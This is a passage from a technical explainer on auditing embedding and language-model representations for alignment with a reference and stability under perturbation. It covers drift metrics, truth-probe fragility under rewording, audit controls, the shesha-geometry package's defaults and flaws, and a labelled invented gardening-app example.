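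Differences in the input might explain some of the disagreement. Chat models take each message in a template of standard markers and sometimes a standard preamble. Raju applied a template to every model that had one. Many base models have none, so the two models in a pair may have received different text for the same prompt. Averaging over all the words would then have added a similar component to every vector from the tuned model. A shift shared by all points changes cosine distances but not CKA, so this could raise the RSA figure much more than the CKA figure. Running both models on identical text would show whether the template contributed to the disagreement.

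One pair compared Pythia-1B with a version trained on data without duplicate documents, and neither model was instruction-tuned. The drift between them was 10.6%, slightly more than the 10.3% for BLOOM-1.1B after instruction tuning, so drift of about 10% need not be a sign of instruction tuning.

A developer can't judge from a drift figure, even an accurate one, whether a change is good or bad. In the Reddit study described earlier, fine-tuning brought the geometry closer to the expert table of symptoms, but this improvement would have shown up as a loss of stability if measured by drift.

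### Early warnings and false alarms

Raju also damaged models on purpose, in one experiment by adding random noise to the weights of 16 language models. The noise was scaled to the spread of each set of weights. The table gives the average change measured with each method.

| Noise strength | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.10 | 11.9% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| 0.50 | 71.6% | 43.0% | 41.4% |

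Procrustes gives the largest figure under weak noise and the smallest under strong noise, so the method that looks most sensitive depends on how badly the model is damaged. Quantizing the weights had a much smaller effect than strong noise, with an RSA drift of 2.1% at eight bits and 6.2% at four.

Raju tested whether drift predicts failure by adding 51 levels of noise to 26 embedding models and measuring how well a classifier could sort SST-2 sentences. Drift correlated with lost accuracy at 0.927 for RSA, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. These correlations pool all the noise levels, and more noise both changes the geometry and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that rises with noise would correlate strongly with lost accuracy. A harder test would be whether models with more drift lose more accuracy at the same noise level.

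With an alarm threshold of 5%, RSA gave a warning before CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same noise level in the other seven. The first warning came at an average noise level of 0.123 for RSA and 0.136 for CKA, a difference of little more than one step in the experiment. Procrustes gave a warning before both in all 26 models, at an average noise level of 0.040. The January appendix reports this, but the main text of both papers emphasises the comparison with CKA.

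The order of the warnings comes largely from applying one threshold to three measures with different scales. At a noise level of 0.10, the average readings were 5.4% for RSA, 3.9% for CKA and 15.4% for Procrustes. If we set the thresholds at about those values, all three would give their first warning at about the same point on average, when classification accuracy had fallen by only 0.4%.

False alarms depend on the threshold in the same way. Among cases where accuracy dropped by less than 1%, Raju reports false alarm rates of 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both RSA and CKA. A figure in the April paper instead gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for RSA, based on 124 observations. RSA therefore has no advantage over CKA here, and Procrustes might simply need a higher threshold.

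The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged model has a higher drift reading than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raju computed it for language models with random LoRA adapters, small matrices that developers normally train to fine-tune a model with less compute. The AUC was 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

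When Raju set the thresholds to allow 5% false alarms, RSA detected 90.2% of the damaged cases and Procrustes 85.4%. The smallest sample that fits both percentages has 41 damaged cases, of which RSA would have detected 37 and Procrustes 35, a difference of only two cases. A developer who already monitors models with CKA or Procrustes would gain little from switching to RSA, provided the threshold suits the method.

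### Telling true statements from false ones

Researchers measure drift by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, but to look for signs of truthfulness in a language model, they compare its representations with the facts. In several studies, they have trained probes on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Such a probe could help catch a model's errors, but only if it still works when the statements are reworded.

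Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple factual sentences, MMLU and OpenBookQA are exam-style tests, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The team altered the statements in several ways:

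- adding typos or stray punctuation
- changing the word order to sound like Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- translating them into French and Spanish
- negating them, which reverses whether they are true

The study used AUC to score three methods. Two were a linear probe and a small neural network, both trained on the activations at a statement's last token. The third, P(True), prompts the model to say whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

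To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier word pieces) )

Here u₁ to u_N are the word pieces of the statement. If a model gives each piece a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text unlike the training data usually has higher perplexity. In a check with OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity closely followed how often a statement's phrases occurred in those data.

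For Llama 3.1 8B on the original True-False statements, the two trained probes and P(True) all had an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for P(True). It also fell on the other three datasets. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size, because slopes are hard to compare across parts of the study. For example, Haller and colleagues report both −1.76 and −0.53 for the neural probe with this model on MMLU.

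Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, so the decline can't be due to an old probe using the wrong direction. True and false statements had become harder for any probe of that type to separate. The activation probes read only the last token, and altering the word order changes which token that is, so information about truth might have moved elsewhere in the sentence. But P(True) uses the model's own answer and also declined, which suggests that the models handled the altered statements less well.

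Negation hardly affected the neural probe, and Haller and colleagues concluded that the representations are robust to it. This result is harder to interpret because the probe was retrained on the negated statements. If a model ignored the word "not" completely, "Paris is not in France" would have almost the same vector as "Paris is in France", but every label in the negated dataset would be reversed. A newly trained probe could reverse its answers and get the same AUC as before. Training one probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements would be a better test.

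A probe used as a monitor needs a direction that stays stable when inputs are reworded, because the probe won't be retrained for every rewording. Haller and colleagues cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which neural truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. True and false statements can therefore remain separable while the direction that a monitor relies on changes.

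Translation lowered the neural probe's AUC more than its effect on perplexity would predict. This might mean that the model stores facts in a way that depends on the language, but translation errors could also have made some labels wrong. Having people check the translated statements would help to distinguish these explanations.

Unfamiliar wording was more of a problem than unfamiliar content. MMLU topics with higher initial perplexity weren't necessarily more fragile. Electrical engineering was relatively unfamiliar at first but held up well, while American history was more familiar and declined sharply. Long questions may partly explain this difference, since topics with longer sentences were sometimes less robust.

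A good match on the original wording didn't guarantee a good match after rewording. For MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUC was higher than for the full set, but as the wording changed, it fell at least as fast. The slopes were −0.67 for both the neural probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 for the full set. The steeper decline may be partly because a higher AUC has further to fall before reaching chance. Even so, a correct answer on a benchmark is poor evidence that the model represents the fact in a way that survives rewording.

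Larger models weren't reliably more robust. With the neural probe, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline (−1.53) and Gemma 3 4B the shallowest (−0.07), although P(True) became slightly more robust with size within the Llama family. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and the much stronger models of 2026 may behave differently.

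## How to audit one representation for both properties

A truth probe that works on a textbook sentence can fail once someone rewrites the sentence, and an auditor who tests only the textbook version will approve the probe. To catch this failure, the auditor needs both a reference and a perturbation, and should choose them before seeing any scores.

### The procedure

1. State the intended use and the decision that depends on the audit, such as whether a help desk should search its articles with a particular embedding model.
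2. Choose a reference that bears on that use. For the help desk, this could be a record of which articles answered which questions. A taxonomy of topics would be easier to get, but a model could match it well and still return the wrong article on the right topic.
3. Choose the perturbation that the use will meet, and how strong it should be. Customers will reword their questions and make typing errors, but nobody will rotate the vectors.
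4. Fix the items, the layer, the pooling (how the vectors for separate words become one), the preprocessing and the distance in advance. Trying 12 layers with four distances gives 48 scores, and the best of them will look good partly by luck.
5. Compute alignment and stability on the same items. Get intervals by resampling whatever the conclusion should generalise over.
6. Compare each score with a null, the score to expect if there were nothing to find, and with a ceiling, the best score anyone could expect.
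7. Report the two scores separately, together with the perturbed representation's match with the reference.

In step 4, the auditor must also decide which results to average. Li and Ni average over interchangeable conditions, such as several wordings of one instruction, and keep separate any condition that the reported result would name, such as "two-shot" in "two-shot accuracy". The help desk's auditor could average over individual customers' rewordings but should report typing errors and translations separately. When a condition is hard to classify, Li and Ni keep it separate, because doing so loses only some statistical power.

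Measured stability should be compared with a ceiling, because some perturbations remove information that no model could recover. If a customer shortens a question to "it doesn't work", even an experienced employee won't find the right article. Giving the perturbed items to people shows how much of the original structure is still recoverable.

Dividing a score by its ceiling is risky when the ceiling is low or uncertain. Li and Ni applied the textbook version of this correction to two measures of how hard training images are, and got correlations above 1 in 70 of 100 classes. Their own method applies the correction only if the reliabilities of both measures are clearly above zero. In most audits, printing the raw score next to the ceiling is enough.

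| Use | Perturbation | Stability score | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting coordinates | keep only the coordinates the use will keep | rank correlation of the remaining distances with the full ones; feature-split score if the choice will be random | RSA or LogME with the task's labels, before and after |
| Comparing training runs | new seed, same data | rank correlation of distances between runs | RSA of every run with the same reference |
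| Retrieval under rewording | users' own wordings | overlap of the top results before and after | share of queries that return a correct result |
| Monitoring fine-tuning | the change in weights | RSA or CKA between versions on identical text | RSA with the structure that should survive, before and after |
| Comparison with human concepts | other examples of each concept | rank correlation of distances between concepts | RSA with human judgements, beside a noise ceiling |

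### Controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the reference's labels among the items | a match due to chance or to a biased measure |
| Push or delete along random directions, with the same strength | an effect that any change of that size would have |
| Run an untrained network with the same architecture | a score due to the inputs or the architecture, without any learning |
| Rotate a copy of the vectors at random | a feature-split score that has nothing to do with the model's own axes |
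| Compare two runs that differ only in seed | a difference no larger than retraining normally produces |
| Fit any rotation on half of the items and score the other half | agreement due to overfitting |
| Set alarm thresholds on unchanged models | an alarm that ordinary variation would trigger |

The rotated copy also helps find mistakes in the code. Linear CKA and RSA with cosine distance should each give the same result before and after the rotation, so any difference beyond rounding error means there is a mistake.

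An untrained network can score well because texts that share many words get similar vectors even from random weights. If a trained model scores only slightly higher, the audit has mostly measured shared vocabulary.

Running the same model twice on the same prompts normally gives zero drift, so any threshold above zero would appear to avoid false alarms. To set the threshold, the auditor should instead compare versions that differ in ways the users would accept, such as repeats of an approved fine-tuning run with new seeds. If the threshold is the largest drift among 20 such comparisons, the next harmless version has about a one in 21 chance of exceeding it.

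Li and Ni ran a similar check on methods for ranking language models. They compared each model with itself on two halves of its prompt set, so any winner was a false alarm. A method that averaged over the zero-shot and two-shot settings produced false alarms in 18.7% of cases, compared with 3.6% for their method, which keeps the settings separate.

### What the software computes by default

Raju's Python package, shesha-geometry, computes many of these scores. pepy.tech's *shesha-geometry* (2026) lists version 0.2.29, from 7 September 2026, as the latest. The defaults below come from the package's *Source code for shesha.core* as it stood in June, so an auditor should check them against the installed version.

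| | `feature_split` | `supervised_alignment` |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | two random halves of the coordinates, 30 times | the representation and a set of labels |
| Distance | cosine | correlation |
| Largest sample | 1,600 items | 300 items |
| Subtracts column means | no | yes |
| Random seed | not fixed | not fixed |
| Output | one number | one number |

An auditor who calls the stability and alignment functions with their default settings may get scores computed on different items and with different distances. The default alignment score would also fail the rotated-copy check, because correlation distance depends on the axes. To make the scores comparable, the auditor can choose one set of items beforehand for both, subtract the column means, select cosine distance in both functions, and raise the sample limits if necessary.

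`supervised_alignment` accepts only class labels. For graded references such as human judgements, the auditor can correlate the list of distances returned by `compute_rdm` with the reference.

According to the release notes for shesha-geometry (2026), version 0.2.20 added optional bootstrap intervals in May. By default, the functions still return a single number. The *Quick Start* examples use random data, so their feature-split and label scores should both be close to zero, and the auditor can run them to test the installation.

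Two of the package's functions, `sample_split` and the similar `anchor_stability`, are unusable. In June, shesha-geometry's *Unsupervised Metrics* still presented `sample_split` as a measure of robustness to which data points are observed. The function draws two random samples of items and correlates their lists of distances, but the corresponding entries in the two lists belong to different pairs of items. In the four-item example, it might compare the distance between dog and wolf with the distance between oak and pine. Even a representation with perfectly reliable geometry would therefore score about zero. shesha-geometry's *What Shesha does not establish* now warns against using either function for scientific inference and says version 0.3.0 will replace them.

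According to the same page, cosine distance is undefined for a vector of zeros, and version 0.2.29 of the package fills in a distance of 1, with a warning. When we applied ReLU to the four-item matrix, pine became (0, 0, 0, 0), so the package would place it at right angles to everything else. This can happen often in sparse representations. If an item has only three nonzero coordinates among hundreds, a random split puts all three in the same half about a quarter of the time, and then every distance for that item in the other half is filled in. Setting `nan_policy='raise'` stops the calculation instead of filling in a distance.

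### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a gardening charity wants an app that identifies plant diseases. A gardener describes the symptoms, and the app shows the five diseases whose descriptions have embeddings nearest to that of the gardener's description. The example and all its numbers are invented.

The auditor chooses 80 plant diseases, each described by a plant pathologist. Several pathologists judge how similar the diseases are, and their judgments serve as the reference. To perturb the input, the auditor replaces the pathologists' descriptions with ones by gardeners, five of whom describe each disease from photographs. Before computing anything, the auditor decides to use the model's final embedding, cosine distance and rank correlation, and to get intervals by resampling diseases.

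| | Trained model (95% interval) | Untrained network | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference, pathologists' wording | 0.71 (0.64–0.77) | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Stability under rewording | 0.38 (0.30–0.46) | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Match with the reference, gardeners' wording | 0.29 (0.21–0.37) | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Correct disease in the first five results | 52% (45–59%) | 21% | 91% |

The ceiling in the top row comes from agreement among the pathologists. For the other rows, pathologists who hadn't seen the photographs worked from the gardeners' descriptions. The best match across 999 shuffles of the reference is 0.09, so the model's 0.71 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

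The auditor may conclude that the embeddings match expert judgement well when pathologists write the descriptions, but much less well when gardeners do. Lost information can't explain most of the drop, because the pathologists did far better with the same text. The untrained network is almost as stable as the trained model, which suggests that much of the remaining stability comes from words the two kinds of description share. The charity shouldn't release the app on these results, since it would leave out the correct disease almost half the time.

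The audit doesn't show that the model lacks information about plant diseases. It also doesn't show that the model's geometry is unstable in general, because the auditor didn't retrain the model, remove any coordinates or change the weights. The audit doesn't explain the failure either. Gardeners might write in a chatty style that moves all their descriptions in the same direction, or they might use different words for particular symptoms. To separate these explanations, the auditor could subtract each set's average vector from the descriptions in that set and measure stability again. If stability rose only from 0.38 to 0.41, a shared shift in style would explain little of the problem.

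### An existing scheme for grounding claims

Philosophers and AI researchers use "grounding" for whatever makes a symbol such as "cat" be about cats. Someone who claims that a system's symbols are grounded might mean that it uses words accurately, copes with disturbances or acquired its abilities in the right way. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) test these properties separately. The auditor has to declare the target meanings, perturbations, items and tolerances in advance.

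The framework's demonstration uses a small neural network that learned to follow commands on a 10-by-10 plane. RED is a landmark at (8, 8) and WEST is one step to the left, so RED WEST should lead to (7, 8). The network succeeds if it ends up within 0.5 of the target. Training included six of the eight combinations of a colour and a direction.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms belong to the system, and did it acquire them by learning? | yes |
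| Preservation | Do single words have the right meaning? | largest error 0.098 |
| Correlational faithfulness | Do combinations have the right meaning? | largest error 0.580 |
| Etiological faithfulness | Does a given mechanism help now, and did training keep it for that reason? | success falls from 87.5% to zero without it; the reason is unknown |
| Robustness | How far does meaning move under a stated perturbation? | up to 0.840 for a disturbance of size 0.5 |
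| Compositionality | Do combinations follow from their parts, and do new ones work? | one of two new combinations works |

The failure was RED WEST. The sum of the network's own positions for RED and WEST is only 0.115 from the target, so the network represented both words well enough but combined them badly. We could not have learned this from the 87.5% success rate alone. The robustness result is for the worst possible direction of perturbation, and the average movement over 256 random directions was only 0.095.

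Quigley and Maynard include reference alignment as an optional measurement, separate from the six criteria. They define it as the difference between the distance separating two representations and the distance separating their target meanings. Unlike a rank correlation, this requires both distances to be on the same scale. They point out that a well-organised geometry can still lead to wrong answers, depending on how it is read.

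In a pilot, Quigley and Maynard applied the framework to word2vec, using 43,981 words with 300 coordinates each. The choice of reference made a large difference. Cosine similarity between words correlated at 0.77 with human ratings of relatedness and at 0.48 with ratings of similarity. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are closely related but not similar. When they reassigned the vectors to words at random as a control, the share of comparisons that agreed with human ratings fell from 78.7% to 49.5%, about chance.

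Their typing-error test shows why an auditor should also decide in advance how to treat missing items. About 87% of misspelled words were missing from the vocabulary, and the procedure dropped them, usually leaving one word of a two-word phrase. The median phrase vector turned by about 43 degrees, or 0.241 on a scale where 1 is the opposite direction. If two word vectors have equal length and are at right angles, dropping either one turns their sum by 45 degrees. The result therefore probably reflects the rule for unknown words more than anything word2vec learned. With three errors per phrase, the procedure excluded the 62% of phrases that lost both words. Counting those phrases as maximally changed would have raised the median from 0.245 to 1.

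A perturbation also has to preserve the meaning that the auditor cares about. Replacing a word with a synonym moved the median phrase by 0.267, while replacing it with an antonym moved it by 0.252. Stability is desirable for synonyms, but for antonyms it means the model is missing an important change in meaning.

The framework has been tried only on a toy network and a word-embedding method from 2013, so its usefulness for current language models is unproven. Quigley and Maynard set no pass mark for robustness in either test and leave each auditor to justify the standard and the tolerances. Auditors may be unable to answer the question about why training kept a mechanism for most commercial models, since doing so would require training records or controlled retraining. An auditor interested only in alignment and stability can leave that question out.

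### Why not one combined score?

Averaging the two scores can hide a low one, although a single number makes models easier to rank when someone has to choose one. For the gardening app, the average of 0.71 and 0.38 is about 0.55. A model that scored 0.55 on both would have about the same average, but it might suit gardeners better and pathologists worse.

This happens with real models too. When Raju deleted the leading principal component of a representation, what remained had a CKA of 0.27 with the original but a feature-split score of 0.95. The average, 0.61, reflects neither result. In Li and Ni's tests on science questions, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points without examples in the prompt but led by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging hid this reversal by putting Qwen 6.4 points ahead. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and in 15 of them one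 model still came out ahead on average.

Taking the lower of the two scores would stop a high score from compensating for a low one, but which score is lower can depend on the measure. The four-item example has an alignment of 0.87 under RSA and 0.70 under angular Procrustes. If its stability were 0.80, the lower score would be stability under RSA but alignment under angular Procrustes.

Alignment and stability also leave open how well the perturbed representation matches the reference. Let a be the original match, b the stability under one particular perturbation and c the match afterwards, all as rank correlations over the same pairs. Then

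ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, c can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. When we stored the four-item matrix with one bit per coordinate, a and b were both 0.87 and c was 0.50, the lowest value the formula allows. This is why step 7 includes c as well. If a use needs one number, c is better than an average, but a low c doesn't show whether the match was poor from the start or disappeared under the perturbation.

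It is safer to set a minimum for each score in advance, based on how serious errors would be, and to consider only the models that meet both. Quigley and Maynard's framework likewise allows an overall verdict only if a system meets every minimum, so doing well on one criterion can't make up for failing another.
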